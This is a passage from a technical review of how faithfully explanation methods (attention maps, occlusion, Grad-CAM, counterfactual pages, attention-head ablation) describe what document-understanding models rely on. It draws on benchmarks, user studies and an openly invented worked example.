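I would trust integrated gradients least on this point. On Tobacco3482, a smaller collection of similar documents, it attributes 74% to the image, compared with 18% on RVL-CDIP. I find such a reversal hard to believe, even between models trained on different collections. Occlusion's figures are closer, at 53% on Tobacco3482 and 59% on RVL-CDIP. Saifullah and colleagues also advise relying on occlusion when the methods disagree.

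Occlusion and raw attention agree more on where the important input is than on what kind of input matters. On two collections of receipts, both gave higher scores to words in the same row as the word being labelled than to words in the same column. Occlusion probably exaggerates this pattern because its sliding window removes eight neighbouring tokens at once, so they share the effect. Raw attention shows the same pattern without such a window, which makes the pattern more credible.

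### How far to trust the ranking

Occlusion's first place needs a discount because the deletion tests repeat its own operation. Both replace features with the same substitutes and record the change in the same output. For feature ablation, one measure is close to a tautology. This measure, called faithfulness estimation, is the correlation

$$r\Big(\{a_k\},\ \{f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})\}\Big)$$

between each feature's score $a_k$ and the drop in output when that feature alone is missing. Feature ablation defines $a_k$ as exactly this drop. Apart from details of scaling, the measure compares the method with itself. Occlusion differs only in its overlapping windows, so it is no surprise that these two methods clearly beat the others on this measure.

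The tests that remove many features together are fairer, because occlusion never measures the effect of removing so many at once. Occlusion ranks well on those tests too. Raw attention shares no operation with any of the measures, which makes its high rank more impressive in this respect.

However, a method can rank high and still explain the model poorly, because its rank depends on the methods it is compared with. KernelSHAP had only 200 runs of the model to estimate a score for every feature, which means 796 scores on a page of 200 words. Saifullah and colleagues acknowledge that reliable estimates are not feasible under these conditions, and that LIME has the same problem. Four of the backpropagation methods also did badly almost everywhere.

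The benchmark also lacks a simple baseline that ranks features by their distance from the word being labelled, without using the model. Half of the 32 pairs involve labelling words, and this baseline might do well on them in a deletion test, because the obvious way to change the label of "42.00" is to remove "42.00" itself. On one collection of receipts, raw attention focused almost entirely on the word being labelled. If the baseline did as well as raw attention, raw attention's good rank on these tasks would reveal little about the model.

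The tests also favour attention because the researchers explained only the label that the model chose. Attention pictures are the same whichever label is being explained, and these tests cannot penalise them for it. An auditor who asked why the model did not choose "fraudulent" would get the same picture as one who asked about the chosen label.

A high robustness rank is not evidence of faithfulness. Saifullah and colleagues added slight noise to the input ten times and measured how much the explanation changed, so a method that drew the same picture for every page would get a perfect score. Attention rollout came first on robustness but wasn't in the top four for faithfulness. *DocXplain* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark of methods on image models that classify pages, has a clearer example. On one of these models, NFNet-F1, DeepSHAP was considerably more stable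 than occlusion but did extremely badly in the deletion test.

### Why the negative experiments can also be right

The experiments on recurrent networks found that very different attention weights could give the same prediction, and that removing the largest weight usually left the label unchanged. These experiments tested whether a particular set of weights was necessary for the prediction. A deletion test measures whether features with larger weights tend to matter more, so attention weights can do reasonably well on it even if they are not necessary.

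In Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing the largest attention weight rarely changed the label, but it did so more often than removing a random one. *DocXEval* can register this kind of partial information because it measures probabilities, so a small drop counts even if the label stays the same. It also removes features cumulatively, so removing the top tenth can remove most copies of evidence that is repeated on a page.

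*DocXEval* also compared raw attention with a different set of methods, which did not include Contrast-CAT or the gradient with respect to the attention weights. Both did better than raw attention in the earlier tests. So the results are consistent if raw attention is clearly better than chance, better than plain gradients on document models, and worse than the best available methods.

This supports a modest use of attention. Over many pages, the features with high weights probably include more of the important ones than a random selection would. But the ranking cannot show that a particular word highlighted in red on a page mattered, and the disagreement over text and image shows that raw attention is a poor guide to which kind of input a model needs.

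Computing time is still a reason to use raw attention on large collections. With the benchmark's window sizes, occlusion needs about 1,100 runs of LayoutLMv3 for a full page. But when a model labels words, each run with a covered region shows the effect on all labels at once. Saifullah and colleagues used this to make occlusion up to 189 times faster on forms averaging 179 words.

### Looking for a Grad-CAM score

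Grad-CAM is not among the 13 methods. In a multimodal transformer it would cover only the image, and the user would have to choose a table of features to apply it to. *DocXplain* also omits Grad-CAM, which is more surprising because all ten of its models are CNNs, the kind of network Selvaraju and colleagues designed the method for. Saifullah and colleagues compared nine existing methods with a new one and mentioned Grad-CAM only in their review of earlier work.

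The new method adapts occlusion to printed pages. It finds connected dark areas at three scales, roughly words, lines and columns, and splits the white background into squares. It then removes one region at a time by turning dark pixels white or white pixels dark, and divides the drop in the model's confidence by the region's area. This gives much sharper pictures than sliding a square across the page, because a highlighted region usually ends where a word or line ends.

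In the deletion tests, the version that removes both print and background did best, while the version that removes only print was about as good as occlusion and DeepSHAP. These tests also turn dark pixels white and white pixels dark, so they favour the new method in the same way that *DocXEval* favours occlusion. Comparing the two versions is still informative. For two of the networks, ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B4, they gave nearly the same curves when the highest-scoring regions were removed first, which suggests that the blank background mattered little to these models.

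In *The Reality of High Performing Deep Learning Models*, a larger study of the same kind of model, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2024) tested nine explanation methods on ten classifiers and two collections, RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482. They found only occlusion and DeepSHAP relatively faithful, so Grad-CAM was either not in the study or among the seven methods that did worse.

The study also found a shortcut in both collections. Scanned documents often have an identification number whose style and position differ between document types, so a model can predict the type from the number alone. The researchers searched for small changes to a page that would change the label, and found that 25% to 50% of predictions on RVL-CDIP depended strongly on seemingly irrelevant features like this, and up to 60% for some page types.

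*DocXEval* contains further hints of the same problem. Saifullah and colleagues listed the words that most often appeared in the top 1% of each explanation. "Tobacco" and "Cigarette" appeared for several page types with no obvious connection to them. But these words are common throughout the documents, which come from the tobacco industry, and very common words like "the" also dominated the lists. Dividing each count by the word's overall frequency would better show whether the models give these words extra weight.

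In *DocVXQA*, a study of question answering, Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025) scored Grad-CAM directly. They tested it on Pix2Struct, a transformer that reads a page image with the question printed at the top and writes an answer. They hid everything except the highlighted regions and checked whether the model could still answer. The second score in the table, ANLS, gives partial credit for answers with small spelling errors.

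| What the model could see | Share of page visible | Accuracy | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 100% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Raw attention, low threshold | 38% | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Raw attention, medium threshold | 20% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Raw attention, high threshold | 8% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Attention rollout | 7% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 18% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| *DocVXQA* | 23% | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Grad-CAM did far worse than raw attention when both selected a similar share of the page. Its regions evidently did not contain what the model needed. This is one result, at one threshold, for one way of adapting Grad-CAM to a transformer. The researchers computed a map for every answer token and combined the maps, which they think may have made them less precise. They do not say which layer they used. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well Grad-CAM works on a CNN that classifies pages. The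 comparison also lacks a random mask of the same size, which might have done just as badly.

Raw attention looks weaker here than in *DocXEval*, perhaps partly because it often highlights the answer but not the words that identify it. When asked which cigarette had a certain slogan, the model correctly answered "Camel", and the attention map highlighted the places where that name appeared, but showing only those regions hides the slogan. The test also favours *DocVXQA* because the network that answered from the masked pages had been trained on that method's own masks.

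### Models that answer from their own highlights

*DocVXQA* differs from attention pictures and Grad-CAM because its heatmap is part of how the model answers. The network first processes the whole page and predicts a mask, which is a relevance value for each patch. It then applies the mask to the page and processes the result again to write its answer. Training minimises three terms together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat y) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{size}}(M) + \gamma\,\mathrm{MSE}(M_p, M)$$

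The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises masks $M$ that are large or ragged, and the third penalises masks that differ from $M_p$. The heatmap $M_p$ comes from ColPali, a separate model that matches the words of a question to parts of a page.

Souibgui and colleagues added the third term because the mask otherwise shrank to the answer alone, covering 2% of the page, with an accuracy of 0.19. With the term, the mask covered 23% and accuracy rose to 0.38. The wider mask is more useful to a reader, who can see that "$180,000" stands next to the word "total". But the network learned to include that context partly because ColPali highlights it, so the context may reflect ColPali as much as how the model found its answer.

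*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a model that links its answer more strictly to its explanations by chaining two of them. It first predicts a heatmap of patches related to the question, again with ColPali as a guide. It then uses the heatmap to adjust its internal features and predicts a box around the answer. Finally, it crops the page to the box and enlarges the crop, which is the only image of the page given to the part that writes the answer.

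Both designs reduce accuracy. The table shows the figures that Indrehus and colleagues compare, including those for PFL-DocVQA, a collection about six times as large as DocVQA.

| Model | DocVQA, ANLS | PFL-DocVQA, accuracy | PFL-DocVQA, ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, no explanation | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| *DocVXQA* | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| CoExVQA | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Some of the loss may come from lower resolution, since the three models divide the page into 4,096, 1,024 and 512 patches. CoExVQA's main difficulty is finding the right place on the page. With the correct box supplied during training and testing, its ANLS on DocVQA rose to 0.87, above the ordinary model's score. CoExVQA's own boxes covered only 37% of the correct area on average.

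The box faithfully shows where the model read the answer, because the final step can read only that region. It doesn't show why the model chose that region. A box around "42.00" looks the same whether the model found the amount by the word "Total" or by its position at the bottom right. The box also doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the text inside it. When asked for the total on a bill, CoExVQA chose a region with no readable text and answered "$1,000.00" instead of the correct 262.05. A user can still see from the box that this answer has no support.

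The question heatmap has a weaker link to the answer. When Indrehus and colleagues set it to zero wherever it overlapped with ColPali's heatmap, accuracy fell from 0.335 to 0.281, compared with 0.323 when they set it to zero everywhere else. The model therefore uses the heatmap, but it keeps more than four fifths of its accuracy without the most relevant part. When the researchers also removed the features of the overlapping patches, accuracy fell to 0.175. The heatmap thus influences the answer and usually marks patches that the model needs, which is a more accurate description than the researchers' conclusion that the model is faithful to its heatmap.

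### What users made of the highlights

Souibgui and colleagues showed 42 people ten pages, each with a question, the correct answer and four masked versions of the page. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they would be answering from the masked page alone, and how clearly it showed only the necessary information.

| Mask | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, high threshold | 2.90 | 2.75 |
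| Raw attention, very high threshold | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| ColPali | 3.97 | 3.02 |
| *DocVXQA* | 4.49 | 3.56 |

The comparison puts raw attention at a disadvantage because people are more confident when they can see more of the page. On DocVQA as a whole, raw attention's two thresholds leave 8% and 4% of the page visible, compared with 23% for the other two masks. The study did not include the version of raw attention with the best accuracy, which shows 38% of the page.

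In a second study, 12 people compared masks from *DocVXQA* and ColPali, and preferred *DocVXQA*'s in 65% of 252 trials. The two masks show about the same share of the page, so this result is better evidence that people like the learned mask. But preferences measure plausibility, because participants could judge whether a masked page contained enough to answer the question but could not know what the model had used.

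Indrehus and colleagues showed 17 people CoExVQA's answers with its explanations and asked them to judge whether each answer was justified. Participants recognised 88% of the correct answers and 91% of the wrong ones. They also tried to answer questions from the explanations alone. They found the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right, but only 15% of the time when it had been wrong, presumably because the box was then usually in the wrong place.

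These results are much better than those of the heatmap studies with bird species and dog breeds, but the task is also easier. Anyone who can read a bill can check whether a box contains its total, without knowing how the model works. People might have caught many of the wrong answers with just the page and the question, so measuring how much the boxes helped would require a comparison group without them. The boxes would probably save a good deal of searching on a long or crowded page. Participants agreed that the box helped them check answers (6 out of 7), and most said they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong.

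## Tests that change the document or the model

Two heatmaps of the same page often disagree, and a third rarely settles which one to believe. Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to the same predictions on four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). A more direct approach is to change the page or the model and record what happens to the label.

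### Why another heatmap may not help

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) also gives a mathematical reason to stop collecting heatmaps. It studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the page and its output for a reference, such as a blank page. It is linear if, roughly, the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which people often count in their favour.

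Three hypothetical models show what completeness can hide. They use only two cues, the word "Proof" and its bold type. Each outputs 1 when both cues are present and 0 when neither is.

| Model | Output without the word | Output without the bold | Score for the word | Score for the bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each cue adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
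| Both cues are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP give each cue a score of 0.5 in every row, because completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1 and the cues play equal parts. An auditor can't use these scores to predict what will happen when a journal stops printing the word, because they are the same for a model that will work as before and for one that will fail on every proof.

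Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result, which covers every complete and linear method and any moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Someone might use the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near a given input, such as whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. In the worst case, the rate of correct answers when the truth is "yes" and the rate when it is "no" add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

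The theorem is a worst-case result. Each method it covers fails on some models, but a particular trained model need not be one of them. Integrated gradients ranked among the more faithful methods in the benchmark on document models. This is compatible with the theorem because a benchmark measures average performance on a few models. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem too broadly, as a result about all feature-attribution methods.

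The theorem covers neither raw attention nor Grad-CAM. A token's attention weights add up to 1 whatever the model's output is, so raw attention is not complete. Grad-CAM discards negative values and then rescales the rest, which breaks both properties. The theorem therefore doesn't show that either kind of picture is unreliable, but being outside its scope is not a reason to trust them.

The practical advice of Bilodeau and colleagues does apply to both. They recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it, which can work better than a complex attribution method.

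### A worked edit test on 1,000 paragraphs

The word "Proof." is red in the heatmap of Mishra and colleagues, and a tester could edit the heading to find out which of its features the image model responds to. Suppose the tester collects 1,000 proof paragraphs that open with a bold "Proof." and makes four edited copies of each. The first three copies keep a word at the start of the paragraph, so position and white space barely change. The fourth is a control that replaces a word of the same length in the middle of the paragraph. All numbers in this example are invented.

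| Version | Correct labels | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | – |
| Neutral bold word instead of "Proof" | 880 | −20 |
| "Proof" in plain type | 875 | −25 |
| Neutral word in plain type | 500 | −400 |
| Control word replaced | 890 | −10 |

The model gets only ten more paragraphs wrong when the word is replaced than when the control word is replaced, a gap that could well be due to chance. The version without either cue shows that it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the word hardly matters and that the heatmap was wrong.

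| Reading of the red patch | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the word matters | Large loss without the word, even in bold | Contradicted |
| Only the bold matters | Large loss without the bold | Contradicted |
| The word and the bold are both necessary | Large loss after either edit | Contradicted |
| Only position or white space matters | Little loss in any version | Contradicted |
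| Either the word or the bold is usually enough | Small losses alone, large loss together | Fits |

Removing both cues loses 400 paragraphs, compared with about 45 if their effects simply added up. The word's effect depends on what else is on the page. Removing it loses 20 paragraphs while the bold is there and 375 once the bold has gone. SHAP averages each cue's effect over the orders in which the cues can be removed, so applied to these counts it would credit the word with 197.5 of the 400 lost paragraphs and the bold with 202.5. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict how many paragraphs are lost by removing the word, with or without the bold.

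On most of these pages, then, the model doesn't need the word, but across the sample it relies on having at least one of the two cues. Deleting one cue at a time understates the importance of any cue that another can replace, and documents contain many such cues. Besides the keyword and its typeface, Mishra and colleagues mention two signs that a human reader would use: the closing square and the unusually high proportion of mathematical characters. Testing every combination of four cues takes 16 versions of each paragraph, which is manageable for a small classifier. Twenty cues would take more than a million, so the tester has to choose what to test, and a heatmap can help with that.

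In the example, the model still labels 500 paragraphs correctly without either cue, perhaps because of their phrasing, the position of the heading or the white space around it. Testing these explanations separately would take further edits, such as moving the heading or closing the gap after it. The double edit also disturbs the page more than the control does, so it needs its own control that replaces one word and switches another between bold and plain.

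A fall from 900 to 880 correct labels could mean that 20 paragraphs lost their correct label, or that 60 lost it and 40 others gained it, so the tester should compare the copies paragraph by paragraph. It is also worth running the reverse test, which adds a bold "Proof." to the start of ordinary paragraphs and counts how many the model then labels as proofs. A high count would show that the heading is sufficient for the label, as well as necessary on many pages.

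Changing the bold must leave a text-only model's output exactly the same, so any change in the output means the test has an error.

### When the edited page looks strange

The main objection to edit tests is that the edited pages look unlike anything in the training data. A proof that opens with a bold "Olive." may confuse the model merely because it is odd. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge the same problem for deleted words.

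The difficulty starts with what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey give two common definitions. If $S$ is the set of features that stay on the page $x$, and $\bar S$ the set that goes, the output without $\bar S$ can be

$$v^{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad v^{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The formula on the left fills the gaps with features from reference pages $x'$, whether or not they fit, which can produce the bold "Olive". The formula on the right averages over realistic pages that share the remaining features. But when a paragraph has a bold opening word and reads like a proof, that word is nearly always "Proof", so the average barely differs from the original output, even if the model relies entirely on the word. The two definitions agree in general only when the features are independent,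 which they almost never are on a printed page.

Testers can reduce the problem by choosing replacements that occur naturally. Mathematics papers are especially suitable because their LaTeX sources are often available. The tester can change the heading command and recompile the paper to get a properly typeset page with "Argument" in place of "Proof", or with the heading in italics, as some journals print it. For invoices and scanned letters, the nearest equivalent is to copy a heading or stamp from another real page.

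Another way to address the objection is to use matched controls, which measure how much damage the editing itself does. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) studied how vision-language models read text in photographs. They used software to paint over the text, recorded how this changed the model's internal vectors, and removed the main directions of that change from the model. Reading accuracy fell by between 64 and 70 percentage points, depending on which of three methods did the painting. They repeated the procedure after painting over areas without text, matched to the text areas in number, size and shape. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points, so traces of the painting can't explain the larger drop. Steinberg and Gal warn that the method works less well for dense documents, where painting over text also tends to damage the layout.

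Retraining the model on edited pages takes more computation, but the edited test pages then resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, trains a new model, and measures the drop in accuracy. If the drop is no larger than after removing random features, the ranking has not found the most informative features.

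Retraining answers the objection, but it tests a new model, which may learn to use different features. In the example, a classifier trained on paragraphs without either cue might get 850 of the 1,000 right by learning the phrasing of proofs. This would show that the pages contain enough other evidence, but not that the original model used it, and the original model's 500 correct labels suggest that it often didn't. ROAR is therefore better for comparing attribution methods than for auditing one finished model.

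### Counterfactual pages

Edit tests require someone to think of the edit. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a generative model to search for a small, realistic change that makes a page classifier switch to a chosen label. The result is a counterfactual page, and a difference map marks what changed.

The search uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce page images by removing noise step by step. The method adds some noise to a compressed version of the original page, then removes it while steering each step in the direction

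$$g = 0.7\,\nabla \log p(\tilde y \mid \tilde x) \;-\; 0.3\,\nabla \lVert \tilde z - z_F \rVert^2$$

with each gradient scaled to length 1. The left-hand term makes the new label $\tilde y$ more likely for the predicted clean page $\tilde x$. The right-hand term keeps that page's compressed version $\tilde z$ close to the original's, $z_F$. A filter discards gradients that would probably fool the classifier without changing anything a person would notice.

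Pages made this way often differ from the original all over, so a refinement step restores as much of the original as possible. It puts back one quarter of the page at a time. If the model still assigns the new label with little loss of confidence, that quarter stays restored. Otherwise the method divides the quarter into four and tries again with each part, down to squares of 16 by 16 pixels. For DiT on RVL-CDIP, refinement cut the average distance from the original to less than a quarter of its previous value, while mean confidence in the new label fell from 99.9% to 93.2%.

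The table shows how often the page received the chosen label.

| Collection | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | DiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | 84.5% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Tobacco3482 | 80.6% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| DocLayNet | 89.1% | 96.4% | 98.8% |

In one example, before refinement, the method turned a letter into a memo by changing the title, the header and the signature. After refinement, changing the header was enough. A heatmap might have highlighted all three areas without showing which of them could change the label. In another example, the method turned a scientific article into a government tender by converting its equations into paragraph headings. This changed the style across the page, which a heatmap would show poorly because it marks locations.

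The method uses the classifier's own gradients to find the change, so high success rates mainly show that the search works. The search also finds only one sufficient change, and restoring the quarters in a different order could lead to another. In the letter example, replacing the header both removes evidence for "letter" and adds evidence for "memo", so it doesn't show that the model needed the original header to recognise a letter.

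Low resolution is the most serious limit for documents. The method works on 256-by-256-pixel images, so ordinary letters are hardly more legible than in LayoutLMv3's image tokens. Counterfactual pages at this size can test headers, signatures and layout, but they can't distinguish the word "Proof" from another short bold word.

### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can also change the model instead of the page. They switch off attention heads by setting each head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then run the model again. If performance falls more than it does when they switch off a random set of heads, the model was using the chosen heads for the task. Using the average usually disrupts the model less, because the later layers may never have received a vector of zeros.

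Much recent work looks for attention heads that read text in generative vision-language models. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched for these heads using images of text that contained a passkey or a target sentence. A head scored a hit when the model wrote a correct piece of the answer while the head's largest attention weight was on the image patch where that answer appeared. Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its DocVQA score from 76.3 to 59.7, while masking 20 random heads lowered it to 75.1.

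Masking the same heads lowered the score on Natural Questions, a set of questions that the model answers from ordinary text input, only from 58.0 to 56.8. Masking 20 heads that copy from text input lowered it to 36.4. General damage to the model can't easily explain this difference.

In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test to models that specialise in transcribing documents. They used one set of pages to choose the heads and switched them off on another. Each comparison set had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set and included none of the top 20. In the table, text error is the share of characters that need correcting, so lower is better. The table score measures how closely a transcribed table matches the correct one, and 1 is perfect.

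| Model and measure | Intact | Without the top 20 heads | Without 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR, text error | 0.033 | 0.337 | 0.086 |
| MinerU2.5, text error | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, text error | 0.021 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| GLM-OCR, table score | 0.964 | 0.061 | 0.932 |
| MinerU2.5, table score | 0.977 | 0.512 | 0.862 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, table score | 0.978 | 0.111 | 0.950 |

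These results support using attention as a source of hypotheses. Both teams chose heads by checking where the largest attention weight fell, and switching those heads off usually did far more damage than switching off random ones. MinerU2.5 is a partial exception, since it still transcribed running text with an error of only 7% with those heads off.

Switching off a single head, however, may not change the output, even if that head attends strongly to the relevant cell. In one example from MinerU2.5, a head put 50% of its image attention on the cell containing "Forbidden" while the model was writing that word. An attention picture of this head would look like an excellent explanation, even though switching off the head alone left the table unchanged. Switching off the top 20 heads turned "Forbidden" into "Allowed". The heads can substitute for each other, much like the word and the bold.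 In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing the top 10 heads raised the text error only from 0.012 to 0.028, and removing the top 20 raised it to 0.409.

How the heads are chosen also matters. Steinberg and Gal chose 93 of the 720 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B because they gave more attention to areas with text than to the background. Switching them off lowered reading accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for random heads. This is a modest effect for so many heads. Huangfu and colleagues used a much stricter condition, requiring a head's largest weight to fall on the right characters at the moment the model wrote them. That may explain why 20 heads were enough in their experiments, though the models and tasks also differ.

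A successful test doesn't justify calling a head a "text-reading head", because the head may also respond to other image content. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) selected heads by their outputs on photographs with a random word printed on top. When they replaced the top 10% of heads with their average outputs, all four models they studied lost the ability to transcribe the word. But when they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". The heads seem to turn image content in general into words, including printed text, which tests on printed words alone would not have shown.

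In Qwen2-VL-2B, Huangfu and colleagues switched off the heads that were important for both transcribing images and copying from text. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present fell by at most 0.56 percentage points, not significantly more than when they switched off random heads. Both findings could be right despite seeming to conflict, because answering "yes" doesn't require the model to name the object.

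### Swapping internal states between two pages

Switching off a head shows that it matters for a task but not what information it passes on. To find that out, researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one feature, copy an internal state from the first run into the second, and check whether the second run's output moves towards the first input's answer.

Huangfu and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in a single character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8". They kept the attention weights from image A but used the value vectors from image B at the patches $E$ where the digit appears. The change to a head's output is then

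$$\Delta o = \sum_{j \in E} \alpha^A_j \,\big(v^B_j - v^A_j\big)\, W^O$$

where $\alpha^A_j$ is the head's weight on patch $j$ in image A, $v^A_j$ and $v^B_j$ are the patch's value vectors in the two runs, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. An attention picture of the constructed heads would be the same before and after the swap. They made this swap in 13 to 17 heads at once in Qwen2-VL-2B, and measured how far the score for "8" rose relative to the score for "3".

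| Content | Pairs | Selected heads | Random heads | Selected heads, unrelated patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 184 | 4.48 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Tables | 105 | 2.43 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Formulas | 128 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The scores moved towards the other image's character in every pair, which is strong evidence that the selected heads pass on which character is on the page. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because the two images are identical outside the changed character. The value vectors at unrelated patches therefore probably hardly differ, and swapping them has little effect regardless of where the head attends. Huangfu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the size of these differences.

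The swap never changed the character the model wrote. In the example with the scores, "8" started 11.9 points behind "3" and was still 6.8 points behind afterwards. The heads affect the answer, but other routes through the network carry enough information to keep it the same.

### What tests inside the model leave open

Switching off a head can have little effect even when the model normally uses that head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes backup heads, which become active only when others are missing. In normal use the original head may perform a function alone, but the test makes it look dispensable. Removing heads in groups helps if the group includes the backups.

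A large effect can mislead too, because the altered model may be in a state that no real page would produce. Replacing a head's output with its average over many pages reduces this risk but does not remove it, because that average may be wrong for the page being tested. Random heads are a useful but partial control. Twenty random heads may have shorter output vectors than the twenty selected ones, so switching them off may disturb the network less.

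The results also depend on the inputs. Steinberg and Gal used everyday photographs to find the directions that carry text, then removed those directions one layer at a time. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing them hurt performance most at layer 18 for the photographs, layer 30 for a general test of text recognition and layer 4 for infographics. A claim that the model reads text "at layer 18" would therefore be wrong for the inputs that most resemble documents.

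The choice of inputs may also explain why two studies disagree on whether the same heads read from images and copy from text. Baek and colleagues found the two sets of heads distinct, with a Jaccard index of 0.35 in Qwen2-VL-7B. The index is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. Huangfu and colleagues found that 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads were the same in the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B. Baek's team asked for a short answer hidden in several images, while Huangfu's had the model transcribe everything. The Jaccard index also cannot reach 1 when the sets differ in size. If all 20 copying heads were among 40 reading heads, it would be 0.5.

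All of these models write text, so the experiments provide a method for testing a classifier such as LayoutLMv3, but no results for one. Switching off a head also doesn't show which feature of a page mattered, so testing a claim about the word "Proof" still requires editing the page. Combining page edits with switching off heads, as in the pairs of images with one changed character, gives the most detailed evidence.

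### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each of the four claims about a word on a page. Attention pictures and Grad-CAM heatmaps are in the last column because they can help researchers decide what to test but can't replace the test.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Use of attention pictures and Grad-CAM as sources of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
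| Access: the information is available to the model | A description of the model's inputs, including the resolution of the image it receives | None needed |
| Response on this page: changing the word moves the score | An edit to the word alone that moves the score clearly more than matched control edits do | Suggest which word or area to edit |
| Need on this page: without the word, the label would be different | Several natural replacements that change the label, while control edits leave it the same | Suggest the word to replace, and possible stand-ins if the label survives |
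| General reliance: labels depend on the word across the pages the model will meet | The same edits on a random sample of those pages, alone and together with likely stand-ins, with the rate of changed labels compared with controls | Suggest cues that recur across many pages, including mislabelled ones |
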